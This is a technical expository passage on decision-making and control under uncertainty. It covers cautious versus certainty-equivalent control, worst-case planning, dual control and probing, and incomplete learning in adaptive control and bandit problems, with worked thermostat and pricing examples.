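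The case for stronger action still holds when the agent can correct the temperature every hour, provided that action has a cost. In the many-step rule for a known system, the response *K* depends on *P*, the future cost of each squared degree that remains. Suppose *a* varies from hour to hour around its mean with variance *s*². This adds *s*²*x*² to the variance of the next gap, where *x* is the present gap. A remaining gap therefore costs more, so *P* rises and *K* rises with it. If the mean of *a*, the effect *b* and both cost weights are all 1, raising *s*² from 0 to 0.25 raises *K* from about 0.62 to 0.69. If action has no cost, *K* stays the same, because the agent already cancels the whole expected gap.

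The harm from uncertainty about *b* is proportional to the size of the action, so an agent can limit it by doing less. Uncertainty about *a* is a reason to do more, because the harm it causes is proportional to the gap, and the agent has to act to close the gap.

In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, Söderström (2002) uses a dynamic model of an economy to study how a central bank should respond to shocks. When the bank is uncertain how persistent inflation is, it may be best to respond more aggressively, because this reduces uncertainty about where inflation will go. Uncertainty about the other parameters still weakens the response. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this exception to Craine, who found it in a one-variable model in 1979, and names three later studies, including Söderström's, that confirmed it in more complex models.

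Central bankers know about this exception to the rule. Jefferson, then the Fed's vice chair, told a conference in April 2024 that the recommended policy in this case tends to be stronger under several quite different ways of handling uncertainty.

### Planning for the worst case

One of those ways drops the averaging. Hansen and Sargent's planner bases its forecasts on a deliberately pessimistic model and solves the problem as a game against an imaginary opponent. The opponent adds a push *w* to each disturbance to make the result as bad as possible, subject to a penalty of θ*w*². The planner chooses the action that does best against this opponent. A large θ keeps the pushes small and brings back the ordinary solution, while a small θ represents serious distrust of the model.

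In the one-variable problem with a known *b*, this planner generally responds more strongly than the ordinary controller. The opponent does the most harm by pushing any remaining gap further from zero, so the planner acts as if gaps were more persistent than in its best-guess model. In QuantEcon's numerical example, the ordinary controller's correction per unit of deviation is 0.52, while this planner's is about 0.57 when θ is 10 and 0.69 when θ is 3.

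Worst-case planning does not always lead to aggressive action. Early applications to monetary policy also found aggressive action, and some economists thought it was inherent to the method, but Barlevy gives a counterexample using Brainard's problem. The planner knows only that the effect of its action lies in some range. If the range includes both positive and negative values, the planner does nothing, since any action could make matters worse. If every value in the range is positive, it acts as if the effect were the midpoint.

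The switch between the two is abrupt. If the shock is 10 and the effect lies between 0.1 and 2, the planner divides 10 by the midpoint, 1.05, and chooses an action of about 9.5. Its worst result is a miss of about 9.05 in either direction, compared with 10 if it does nothing. If the bottom of the range moves from 0.1 to −0.1, its action drops from 9.5 to zero. This large change protects only a small gain in one extreme case, and Barlevy reasonably finds the approach less appealing because of it. A planner that averages over the possibilities would hardly change its action.

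When the persistence of shocks is uncertain, Barlevy's worst-case planner responds more strongly than it would if it assumed the midpoint of the range, because missing a persistent shock does more harm than overreacting to a brief one. A planner that assigns symmetric probabilities and averages also responds more strongly. Whether uncertainty calls for a stronger or weaker response therefore depends mainly on what the planner is uncertain about. It can also depend on which outcome is measured. In another of Barlevy's examples, the planner has two targets and doesn't know the rate at which it can trade one off against the other. Preparing for the worst case makes it keep closer to one target and let the other drift further.

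### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

Engineers came to worst-case planning in a different way. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller is optimal if its model is right. By the 1970s, engineers knew that a simpler version, which has direct measurements of the whole state and acts continuously, also tolerates large model errors. With a single control input, it keeps the system stable even if actions have just over half the effect the model predicts, or many times that effect. It was natural to hope that the full LQG controller, which uses a filter to estimate the state, would keep some of this tolerance.

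John Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) showed that LQG controllers, though optimal for their model, have no guaranteed tolerance for error in how strongly their actions affect the system. Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, both of which grow if left alone. The controller can push only the second, and a noisy sensor reads only the first. The controller is optimal for this system and stable if the model is exact. Suppose the penalty on the state is weighted 60 times as heavily as the penalty on the action, and the disturbances are 60 times as strong as the sensor noise. The state then grows without bound if actions are just over 1 per cent stronger than the model predicts, or a little more than 7 per cent weaker. The tolerance shrinks towards zero as the two ratios rise.

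The weakness is in the filter, which uses the model after every action to predict how far the action should have moved the state, and attributes any difference to disturbances and sensor noise. If the model is slightly wrong about the effect, the filter wrongly attributes part of the controller's own push to outside causes. The controller then responds to this mistake with another push. High cost weights and strong disturbances make both the controller and the filter react strongly, so a small error grows as it goes round the loop.

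The controller's expected cost does not reflect any of this, because the calculation treats the model's coefficients as exact. The agent has allowed for a great deal of noise, but not for an error in *b*. This is consistent with Mania and colleagues' guarantee for certainty-equivalent control, which applies only when the model's error is below a limit that depends on the system and can be very small.

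Doyle proved that an optimal controller is not guaranteed to tolerate model errors, though many do so well. An engineer therefore has to check each design, for instance by changing the assumed effect of the controls by 10 or 20 per cent and seeing whether the loop stays stable. Robust control, the branch of engineering that makes tolerance of model errors part of the design problem, developed in the following years, partly in response to such failures.

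## Probing: acting in order to learn

The cautious rule protects an agent from overshooting, but it accounts for only the next hour. Most agents will act for many hours, and a better estimate of *b* would be useful in all of them. The quality of that estimate depends partly on what the agent does now.

### Learning by accident

As before, an action *u* cuts the variance of the agent's belief about *b* from σ² to

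σ²*Q* / (*u*²σ² + *Q*),

so a larger action teaches more, whichever direction it pushes. Take the room that is 10 degrees too warm, with *a* = 1, free power and σ² = *Q* = 1. The table shows what the two planners do and learn when the best guess of *b* is 0.5, and when it is only 0.05. The expected squared gap leaves out the noise.

| Best guess of *b* | Planner | Setting | Expected squared gap | Variance of *b* afterwards |
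|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Certainty-equivalent | −20 | 400 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | Cautious | −4 | 80 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | Certainty-equivalent | −200 | 40,000 | 0.000025 |
| 0.05 | Cautious | −0.5 | 99.75 | 0.80 |

With a best guess of 0.5, the certainty-equivalent planner typically misses by 20 degrees, but it learns almost exactly what the unit does from the miss. The cautious planner is left with more than 20 times as much variance in its estimate of the unit's effect. But over two hours, the certainty-equivalent planner's squared gaps add up to at least 400, while the cautious planner could switch the unit off after the first hour and expect a total of about 160.

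The reckless planner's learning is also unreliable, because it depends on actions carrying little penalty. If the penalty on power is *U* = 1 and the best guess is 0.05, the certainty-equivalent setting is also −0.5, so this planner learns as little as the cautious one.

### Turn-off

In the table's last row, the cautious planner uses half a notch of cooling, which lowers the expected squared gap from 100 to 99.75 and leaves 80 per cent of the variance in place. The agent does little because it is uncertain, so it learns little and stays uncertain. Control engineers call this turn-off. Klenske and Hennig show that as σ² grows, the cautious action shrinks towards zero and the variance after the action approaches the variance before it, even when the room is far from its target.

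If *b* is constant, turn-off is often temporary, because each small action adds a little evidence and the actions grow as the variance falls. If *b* drifts, turn-off may never end. Suppose wear and dirt add 0.25 to the variance every hour. The cautious agent then starts its second hour with a variance of 1.05, higher than at the start of the first, and will choose an even smaller setting if its best guess and the gap have not changed. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of lecture slides from DTU Compute, therefore recommends cautious controllers for systems with constant or nearly constant parameters and calls them unsuitable for time-varying systems in general.

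The agent can also start with a best guess that gives it no reason to act. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) has an example in which the expected effect of every action is zero while the agent's knowledge stays at its starting value of one half. An agent that learned only passively would never act or learn anything.

### Planning over beliefs

To give learning its proper weight, an agent has to predict what it will believe later as well as what the temperature will be. Feldbaum's approach was to treat the belief as part of the state and apply dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its last step. For the room, the enlarged state consists of the gap *x*, the best guess μ and the variance σ². Let V*ₙ* be the lowest expected cost when *n* hours remain, with V₀ = 0. Then

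V*ₙ*(*x*, μ, σ²) = min over *u* of E[*x*′² + *Uu*² + V*ₙ*₋₁(*x*′, μ′, σ′²)].

Here *x*′ = *ax* + *bu* + noise is the next gap, σ′² is the reduced variance given above, and the new best guess is

μ′ = (μ*Q* + σ²*u*(*x*′ − *ax*)) / (*u*²σ² + *Q*).

For each possible setting, the agent considers every temperature that might follow, the belief it would then hold, and the best it could do from there. It averages over its present uncertainty about *b* and over the noise. The dual planner solves this equation in full. The certainty-equivalent planner solves it with σ² set to zero, and the cautious planner keeps σ² but treats its later beliefs as if they did not depend on *u*.

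Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, prove an identity for beliefs of this kind that shows why learning is valuable. Whatever the action, the expected value of μ′² + σ′² equals μ² + σ², so any variance that an action removes reappears as spread in the new best guess. If the present guess is near zero, an informative action will probably move it well away from zero in either direction, giving the agent an estimate it can use.

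### The best first action over two hours

Klenske and Hennig work through a two-step problem, the shortest in which probing can help, since nothing learned in the last step can be used. The second action follows the cautious formula, using the agent's belief at that point. To find the best first action, they drew many random values of *b* and of the noise, computed the total cost of each possible first action for every draw, and averaged the results. The average cost was lowest at two first actions, one on either side of zero, so the best plan began with a deliberate push.

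The same happens in the room example. Suppose the room is 10 degrees too warm, power is free, *a* = 1, the best guess of *b* is exactly zero, and σ² = *Q* = 1. A setting of *u* adds *u*² to the expected squared gap after the first hour, so an agent that looks one hour ahead leaves the unit off. The expected squared gap is then 101 after the first hour and 102 after the second, for a total of 203. The best first setting over two hours is about 3.4 notches, which raises the expected squared gap after the first hour to about 113 but lowers it after the second to about 31, so the total falls to about 144.

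Heating first works as well as cooling first, because the agent learns just as much about what the unit does from a push in either direction. After the push, the variance of *b* is 0.08 and the new best guess is typically about 0.96 away from zero, so the agent can remove most of the gap in the second hour. If the original best guess were 0.05, cooling first would be better than heating first by about 7, but heating first would still be better than leaving the unit off by more than 50.

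Probing does not always require a large change of plan. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson computed the optimal policy for a simple problem with one unknown number, replacing the bell-shaped noise with a coin flip between −1 and 1, and compared it with the action that tracks the best guess. The two differed noticeably only when the best guess was close to zero and the variance was large, and in those cases the optimal action was larger. A cautious planner turns itself off under the same conditions.

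### Why the exact plan is rarely computable

Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, remarks that the optimal solution is fairly easy to characterize but hard to compute. The equation for V*ₙ* fits on one line, but even the two-hour problem has no exact formula, because the second action is a ratio of polynomials in the first hour's result, and the average of that ratio over a normal distribution has no closed form. Each further hour raises the degree of the polynomials. Klenske and Hennig could solve two steps by sampling, but knew of no one who had solved longer problems with continuous states that way.

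The usual alternative is to store V*ₙ* in a table with one entry for each possible belief. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson needed a grid of 9,801 beliefs and 401 possible actions for a single unknown number. With six unknown numbers, a normal belief has 27 parameters (6 means and 21 variances and covariances). Ten grid values for each would require 10²⁷ entries, before counting the physical state. A coarser grid saves memory but gives worse decisions. In *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control*, dynamic programming matched the paper's approximate method in one and two dimensions. In three dimensions, where the grid had to be coarse, it scored 43.0 against the approximate method's 35.3 (lower is better). According to *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026), exact dual control is still tractable only for relatively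 small problems.

Engineers therefore approximate. Many methods, as *Adaptive dual control* (2002) explains, start from a cautious controller and add a term to its cost that depends on how good the parameter estimates will be after the action. In the room, the agent could minimize the expected squared gap plus λσ′², where λ is the price it puts on remaining variance. With a best guess of zero and σ² = *Q* = 1, this means minimizing

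*u*² + λ / (1 + *u*²).

If λ is 1 or less, the best setting is zero. If λ is 100, the best setting is 3 notches in either direction, close to the 3.4 of the exact two-hour plan. The method is cheap, but somebody has to choose λ. The right value depends on how many decisions lie ahead and how much they depend on *b*, and these are the things the full dynamic program would have worked out. (Reinforcement learning has its own approximations, such as exploration bonuses.)

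### Tse's simulations

In the early 1970s, Edison Tse, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Lewis Meier developed one of the first methods to estimate the value of learning instead of having a designer set it. The method summarizes the belief by its mean and covariance. For each candidate action, it plans the remaining steps as if the resulting estimates were exact, then estimates how much the remaining uncertainty would add to the plan's loss, including the effect of future readings. It searches for the action with the lowest total loss, applies it, takes a new reading and repeats the process.

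Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, tested this controller on a simulated system with three state variables and six unknown parameters. In the first task, the controller had to bring one variable close to 20 at the final step. In the second, it also had to bring the other two to zero. Both tasks penalized control effort only lightly and did not penalize the system's state before the final step. Tse ran each controller 20 times on each task, with the same noise for all. One controller was given the true parameters, to provide a performance bound that no learning controller could reach.

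| | Known parameters | Certainty-equivalent | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First task:** average cost | 6 | 114 | 14 |
| Highest cost in 20 runs | 20 | 458 | 53 |
| Average squared miss | 12 | 225 | 22 |
| Control effort before the last step | 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| **Second task:** average cost | 15 | 104 | 28 |
| Highest cost in 20 runs | 35 | 445 | 62 |
| Average squared miss | 28 | 192 | 32 |
| Control effort before the last step | 1 | 7 | 12 |

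The dual controller's average cost was about an eighth of the certainty-equivalent controller's on the first task and about a quarter on the second. It used more effort than the other controller on both tasks, much of it early, when the only benefit was information. Its early effort was greater on the second task than on the first because the target was harder to hit and good estimates were more useful.

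The certainty-equivalent controller did slightly better on the harder task because that task required it to act sooner, and it learned from acting. For about the first 12 steps it used roughly the same effort on both tasks and learned about equally little. The first task required moving only one variable, which the controller could do almost at the last moment, so it kept waiting and reached the end with poor estimates of what its actions did. The second task required bringing all three variables to chosen values, which takes three steps, so the controller began to push harder after step 12. This also improved its estimates, an effect Tse calls accidental learning.

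Twenty runs are too few to show that the certainty-equivalent controller's cost really fell. Its cost varied so much between runs that each average has a standard error of roughly 25 to 30, larger than the difference between 114 and 104. But the cost of the controller with known parameters more than doubled on the harder task, and Tse's plots of the estimation errors show the extra learning directly. The dual controller's lead is far too large to be due to chance.

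The size of that lead depends on the test. Tse gave every run the same true parameters, and all six lay between about 1.3 and 2.8 standard deviations from the controllers' initial guesses. If the controllers' starting beliefs were right, parameters that far off would be drawn less than once in a thousand times. Planning on an initial guess works worst when the guess is that bad, so the dual controller's advantage would probably have been smaller on average over more typical systems.

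The dual controller was also slow. One run took 45 seconds on a UNIVAC 1108, a mainframe of the time, compared with 6 seconds for the certainty-equivalent controller. Tse thought the method was best suited to problems, such as those in economics, where hours or days pass between decisions.

### When small actions give weak readings

So far the agent has been learning about *b*, which stays the same or changes slowly. An agent may also need to act in order to see where it is. The thermometer in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem is equally accurate whatever the agent does, but many sensors are not. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, study a system in which the agent knows the dynamics exactly and sees the state only through the reading

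*y* = *C*·*u*·*x* + noise.

The action multiplies the signal but not the noise, so a large action gives a clear reading and an action of zero gives only noise.

A certainty-equivalent controller does badly here because its action is *K* times its estimate of the state. When the estimate is small, the action is small and the reading is weak. The reading therefore barely corrects the estimate, which shrinks as the system settles, making the next action even smaller. If the first estimate is zero, the controller never acts and never receives any information, even though disturbances keep moving the real state. It then performs the same as an open-loop plan, which fixes every action in advance.

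Whether the controller escapes depends on how much information its own actions bring in. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues measure this by

*q* = *A*²*K*²*C*²Σ̄² / σ_z²,

where *A* is the share of the state that persists without control, Σ̄ is the variance of the state for an agent that receives no information, and σ_z² is the variance of the sensor noise. Let *D* be the share of the state that persists after the controller's correction. Near zero, each step multiplies the expected square of the estimate by about *D*² + *q*. If this is below 1, the estimates die away, and the information dies away with them.

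They derive four thresholds for *q*, using the open-loop plan as the baseline. Suppose 90 per cent of the state persists, one unit of action moves it by one unit, the cost weights state and action equally, the disturbances have a variance of 1, and *C* = 1. The thresholds are then about 0.055, 0.12, 0.87 and 3.4, which correspond to the following levels of sensor noise.

| Variance of sensor noise | *q* | Best policy's gain over open-loop | Certainty-equivalent gain over open-loop |
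|---|---|---|---|
| Above 118 | Below 0.055 | Stays bounded | Stays bounded |
| 7.5 to 53 | 0.12 to 0.87 | Grows in proportion to time | Stays bounded |
| Below 1.9 | Above 3.4 | Grows in proportion to time | Grows in proportion to time |

With a very poor sensor, gathering information loses more than it gains, and even the best policy gains at most a fixed amount from its readings. With a good sensor, ordinary control actions are informative enough, provided the first estimate is not exactly zero. In the middle row, the loss from not probing grows in proportion to time, because the hidden state keeps changing and old readings go out of date, so the agent has to keep probing. If *b* were constant, one good probe might be enough.

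Computing the optimal policy is hard even here, so Maynard-Zhang and colleagues proved the middle result without it. They built a simple policy that follows the certainty-equivalent rule but adds a push of fixed size when the estimate is small, the uncertainty is near its maximum and some minimum time has passed since the last push. Since this policy's gain grows in proportion to time, the optimal policy's must as well. In simulations, the probing policy began to beat the open-loop plan near the second threshold, as the theory predicts. For small *q*, it lost more than it gained.

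The theorems only partly settle the ranges missing from the table. They do not determine how much the best policy can gain between the first and second thresholds, or how much the certainty-equivalent controller gains between the third and fourth. All the thresholds are for scalar systems, with one state variable and one action. The agent also does not have to learn the dynamics. If it did, it would have another reason to probe.

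A small action can be more informative than a large one. In Corva's example, the sensor's noise variance is 1 + *x*², so the sensor is most accurate near zero. An action of 0 keeps the state there, while an action of 2 moves it to where the sensor is poor. The action of 0 yields about three times as much information. An agent that probes therefore needs to know what makes its readings informative, rather than simply acting more strongly.

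### Randomizing against the worst case

All these planners average over a probability distribution. In his *Dual Control* slides, Rantzer moves away from averages because the dynamic program is prohibitively complex and its solution is not robust when the assumed structure is wrong. His alternative is a game like Hansen and Sargent's, except that the opponent chooses the unknown parameters as well as the disturbances.

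Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, solves one version exactly. Actions carry no penalty, the agent sees the whole state, and it knows the effect of its actions except for their sign, as if the heating unit might be wired backwards. The agent also knows the factor α by which the state grows or shrinks in one step, but not the direction in which the state turns. If α is above 1, no fixed linear rule can keep the system stable under both signs, so the agent has to learn.

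The optimal policy depends on a score that measures how strongly past data favour the best-fitting model. If the score is at least 2α²|*x*|², the agent treats that model as true and follows the certainty-equivalent rule. Otherwise it randomizes its action. The average action then shrinks in proportion to the score, but its average squared size stays at α²|*x*|², as under certainty equivalence.

Suppose α = 1, the room is 10 degrees too warm, and the agent is unsure only of the sign of the unit's effect. With no data, it can toss a coin between 10 notches of cooling and 10 of heating. With a score halfway to the threshold, it can choose the direction that looks right with probability 3/4 and the opposite direction otherwise. Either way, it acts at full strength and so learns the sign quickly. Randomizing also protects it from an opponent who, knowing that the agent would always push one way,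 could choose the sign that made the push harmful.

Barlevy's worst-case planner had the same doubt about the sign of its action's effect, and it did nothing. It had only one decision to make, so it could not use anything it learned by acting. When a planner can use what it learns in later decisions, planning for the worst case can require a full-strength action in a random direction.

The threshold rises with the square of the agent's current distance from its target, so an agent that is far away needs stronger evidence before it stops randomizing. Rantzer simulated systems with 10 and 100 state variables in which the agent had to synchronize one moving object with another. It succeeded after almost exactly 10 and 100 steps, respectively, when it had enough data to estimate every direction of movement. After that, its estimates improved more slowly, because small errors require only small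 actions, which produce less data.

*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) allows more doubt about the effect of the action, which can vary in size and direction within known limits. The agent has a single control and knows how the system behaves without it. The paper gives a guaranteed upper bound on the cost, and its policy has the same two phases, random while data are insufficient and certainty-equivalent afterwards. In the example, one part of the state grows by 10 per cent a step if left alone, while the other halves. The system started almost entirely in the part that halves. The controller did nothing for three steps because exploration was not yet worthwhile, then randomized once and quickly learned the effect of its actions.

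Sometimes an agent should never start. Jia (2026), in *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control*, finds the exact point at which learning begins to pay in a small worst-case problem. An unknown number *h* lies between −*H* and *H*. The ideal action is −*h*, and the agent pays half the squared distance from that action for each unit of time. Its readings drift at a rate of *h* times its action, so it learns nothing by doing nothing. Even so, doing nothing for the whole time *T* gives the best worst-case result exactly when

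*H*⁴*T* ≤ 1/2.

The agent should experiment only if it has more than 8 units of time when *H* is 0.5, or more than 128 when *H* is 0.25. Just beyond this boundary, learning helps only slightly, because the gain grows with roughly the fourth power of the distance past it.

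## How an agent can settle on a wrong model

Jia's threshold marks cases where an agent is right not to experiment. An agent that plans on its best guess may also stop experimenting when it should continue, and may never discover the mistake. Its estimate determines its action, which determines the data it sees. Those data can agree with a wrong estimate, because a wrong model may still correctly predict the results of the one action the agent keeps taking. Settling permanently on a wrong model in this way is called incomplete learning.

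### A better option abandoned

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. It knows that the old option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The new option does so with probability 0.7, but the agent starts with a uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. It always picks the option with the higher estimated probability of reward, and picks the new one if they tie.

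After *s* successes and *f* failures, the agent's estimate for the new option is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2), which is at least 0.5 exactly when *s* is at least *f*. The agent therefore stays with the new option until failures outnumber successes. It then switches to the old option and gets no more data about the new one, so its estimate never changes again.

The lead of successes over failures behaves like a gambler's fortune. It starts at 0, rises by 1 with probability 0.7 and falls by 1 with probability 0.3, and the agent quits if it reaches −1. Let *h* be the probability that this ever happens. With probability 0.3 the first try fails and the agent quits at once. Otherwise the lead is 1, and it must fall by a full step twice, each time with probability *h*. So

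*h* = 0.3 + 0.7*h*²,

which has the solutions 1 and 3/7. The right one is 3/7. The probability of quitting within *n* tries starts at 0 when *n* is 0, and if it is at most 3/7 for *n* tries, the same equation keeps it at or below 0.3 + 0.7 × (3/7)² = 3/7 for *n* + 1.

The agent thus has a 43 per cent chance of abandoning the better option forever, after which it loses an average of 0.2 a step. A failure on the first try accounts for 30 of the 43 percentage points.

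After one failure, the agent's estimate for the new option is 1/3, but its posterior still gives a probability of 1/4 that the new option is better. The fault is that the agent ignores this probability when it chooses, not that its beliefs are wrong. Caution would not help, because the expected payoff depends only on the posterior mean, so a cautious planner makes the same choices as a certainty-equivalent one.

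The agent leaves out the value of information. After that first failure, trying again lowers the expected reward on that step by 0.5 − 1/3 = 1/6. With probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, the next two tries both succeed and raise the estimate to 0.6, which adds 0.1 to the expected reward on every later step. Under its own posterior, an agent with more than 12 steps left should therefore try again.

### Optimal agents can stop too

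Valuing information correctly makes this outcome less likely but doesn't always prevent it. In *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (2017), Keskin and Zeevi credit Rothschild with showing this in 1974 and with coining the term "incomplete learning". Rothschild's agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans over an infinite future, giving less weight to later rewards. Even its best policy can have a positive probability of failing to find the best option.

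The two-option example shows why. Suppose the agent gives each step 90 per cent of the weight of the one before, and its first two tries of the new option fail, which happens with probability 0.09. Its estimate for the new option is now 0.25, so trying it again would lower the expected reward on that step by 0.25. Even if that try revealed the new option's true probability exactly, the expected gain on each later step would be only 1/64, because the posterior gives the new option just a 1 in 8 chance of being better. The later steps together weigh as much as nine present ones, so the information is worth at most 9/64, or about 0.14. This is less than the 0.25 the agent would give up, so it is right to stop, although bad luck has misled it about the new option.

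Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, prove that an agent can get stuck even if it can vary its action smoothly, and so could always experiment slightly with little loss. Their agent has finitely many possible models, and one of its actions is uninformative because every model predicts the same results from it. The agent learns only a little at each step when its belief is close to the one at which that action looks best, and it learns less the closer its belief gets.

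Suppose each step multiplies the belief's distance from that point by either 1/2 or 3/2, with equal probability. The average distance stays the same, but one move of each kind leaves only 3/4 of the original distance, so the belief tends to move toward the point and stay near it. Loertscher and McLennan give conditions under which this happens to an agent that cares only slightly about the future. An agent that values the future almost as much as the present should generally avoid nearly uninformative actions and jump from one side of them to the other. The best two-hour plan for the room similarly began with a firm push in either direction.

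### Why a settled model is never too hopeful

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, worked out what a certainty-equivalent agent learns in a controlled Markov chain, a system in which the current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent has a finite list of candidate models and a control rule for each. At every step it picks the model that gives its data the highest probability and follows that model's rule. Its choice converges to a model that correctly predicts what happens under that model's own rule but may be wrong about every action the rule avoids.

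Mandl found in 1974 that such an agent arrives at the true model if no two candidate models make the same prediction for any action in any state. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* that this condition fails even for a choice between two options. In the example above, all the candidate models make the same prediction about the old option.

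In the room with the heating and cooling unit, a wrong model's predictions can match the results exactly. Suppose the agent knows neither *a* nor *b*, both of which are really 1, that the charge for power is *U* = 1, and that only the next hour counts. The best setting is −*x*/2. If the agent believes that *a* is 5/6 and *b* is 1/2, it chooses −*x*/3 and expects 5/6 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 of the gap to remain. The gap that actually remains is also 2/3, because 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Every reading fits the model, apart from noise, and the agent's total penalty stays at 5/9 of *x*² instead of 1/2. *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) describes the general problem: as the control rule settles down, the data show only the combined behavior of the system and the rule, not *a* and *b* separately.

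In both examples the agent's model is too pessimistic, because a settled model can underrate the best achievable result but can't overrate it. If the model predicted a better result than is achievable, the agent would try for it and discover the error. Once the agent has settled, its model correctly predicts the results of the policy it follows. That policy is the best one according to the model, so the best result the model predicts for any policy is the one the agent actually gets, which can't be better than the true best.

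In 1982, Kumar and Becker proposed an agent that scores each model by how well it fits the data, plus a bonus for models in which the agent could do well. The bonus must grow without limit so that the agent keeps reconsidering options it may have underrated, but more slowly than the amount of data so that the evidence eventually outweighs it. Mete and colleagues proved that a rule of this kind keeps regret to the order of log *T* over *T* steps. Their proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy, so it doesn't cover environments where the agent can do permanent damage.

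Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, applied the idea to neural networks. Agents such as DreamerV3 fit a world model to their data and then train a policy inside that model, which the paper compares to certainty equivalence. The new method adds a term to the model's training that biases imagined transitions towards higher rewards. On Atari 100K, a set of video games with a small allowance of experience, the average score rose from 97 to 153 per cent of the human level. In much longer training runs, the method nearly doubled the score on Private Eye, where rewards are rare, but did not raise it on Montezuma's Revenge, which is also hard to explore. This kind of optimism suits video games because the agent can try an overrated action and start again.

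### Repeated least squares

Repeated estimation can fail even in smoother problems. In 1976 Anderson and Taylor simulated an agent that steers a response towards a target, re-estimating the effect of its action by least squares after every reading. Its estimates converged to the truth. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, disproved the conjecture that they always would, with a case in which the action can move to the edge of its permitted range and stay there. If a response follows a straight line with an unknown slope and starting level, the agent can't learn both from one setting, because any amount of data from that setting fixes only one point on the line.

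A shop that sets prices has the same difficulty. Suppose it sells an average of 10 − *p* items a day at price *p*, but believes it sells 4 − *p*/4. It charges 8, the best price under its belief, and expects to sell 2 items a day. It does sell 2 on average, and takes in 16 a day. It would sell 5 items and take in 25 if it charged 5. Den Boer and Zwart proved in 2014 that a seller who always charges the price that looks best can, with positive probability, settle on a wrong price.

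Keskin and Zeevi showed that neither a second unknown nor a limit on the action is needed. In their model the response is

*y* = θ*x* + noise,

where *x* is the action and θ is unknown. In one simulation θ was 2.5, the noise had a standard deviation of 3, and the agent set *x* to its estimate of θ minus 1. An estimate of 1 therefore leads to an action of 0, which produces a reading of pure noise and leaves the estimate at 1 for good. The agent started with an action of 1. In about 20 per cent of 2,000 runs the estimate converged to 1, and the same runs were still there after 30,000 steps.

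The least-squares formula explains the two outcomes. After *t* steps the error in the estimate is

(*x*₁ε₁ + … + *x*ₜεₜ) / (*x*₁² + … + *x*ₜ²),

where the ε's are the noise terms. The denominator measures how much information the agent has gathered. If it grows without limit, the estimate converges to the truth. If the actions shrink fast enough for the denominator to stay finite, the estimate converges to 1. Keskin and Zeevi proved that both the estimate and the denominator behave in one of these two ways, and that getting stuck always has a positive probability. The cautious planner's turn-off looks similar, but here the agent has no aversion to uncertainty at all.

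An agent can stay stuck on a wrong model even when the world changes. When Keskin and Zeevi let θ move back and forth between 2.5 and 4.5, about 20 per cent of runs still ended at 1. The agent escapes if θ drifts steadily away from 1 faster than a critical rate. It can also escape by discarding older data. If it estimates θ only from a recent stretch of small actions, the denominator is small, so noise makes the estimate swing widely and moves it away from 1. Keskin and Zeevi proved that an agent that suitably adjusts how far back its data goes avoids incomplete learning without deliberate experiments.

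### When learning takes care of itself

Agents that never explore on purpose often do well. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) show exactly when such agents succeed and when they fail, provided the set of possible models is finite. In their terms, a decoy is a model that recommends an action that is not really the best but correctly predicts that action's results. If none of the agent's models is a decoy, an agent that always takes the action that looks best has regret that grows only as the logarithm of time. If there is a decoy, then for some starting data the agent has a positive chance of following it forever, and its expected regret grows in proportion to time.

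In the two-option example, every model that gives the new option a probability below 0.5 is a decoy. If the agent had known that the two probabilities add up to 1.2, there would be no decoys, because it could subtract the known 0.5 to get 0.7. The same test explains another of Keskin and Zeevi's results. If their agent knows in advance that θ is at least 1.5, it can never reach the estimate of 1, and it learns θ with certainty.

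The theorem guarantees only a minimum probability of getting stuck, which can be extremely small. Whether a decoy exists also depends on the true model, which the agent doesn't know. If the new option's true payoff were 0.3, the agent would be safe, since it would either leave the option alone or try it and learn this. Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys are typical in most standard problems where the agent faces the same choice every time, including those where payoffs are linear in an action's features. They describe the cases where the agent can do without exploration as so easy that any reasonable method would succeed.

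Varied circumstances can remove the decoys. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies an agent that sees each case's features before choosing, like a doctor who knows a patient's history before choosing between two drugs. Each drug's benefit is a linear function of the patient's features. The paper's condition, covariate diversity, requires that the patients on either side of any dividing line through zero still vary in every direction.

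The simplest example has one feature *x*, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and two drugs with benefits β₁*x* and β₂*x*. If the doctor's estimate of β₁ is higher, patients with positive *x* get drug 1 and those with negative *x* get drug 2. If the estimate of β₂ is higher, the groups swap drugs. Each drug goes to half of the patients whatever the doctor believes, so the doctor keeps learning about both. Bastani and colleagues proved that under this condition an agent choosing between two options needs no exploration to achieve the best possible growth rate of regret. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) goes further, showing that under its own diversity conditions hardly any other method can do much better on the same problem.

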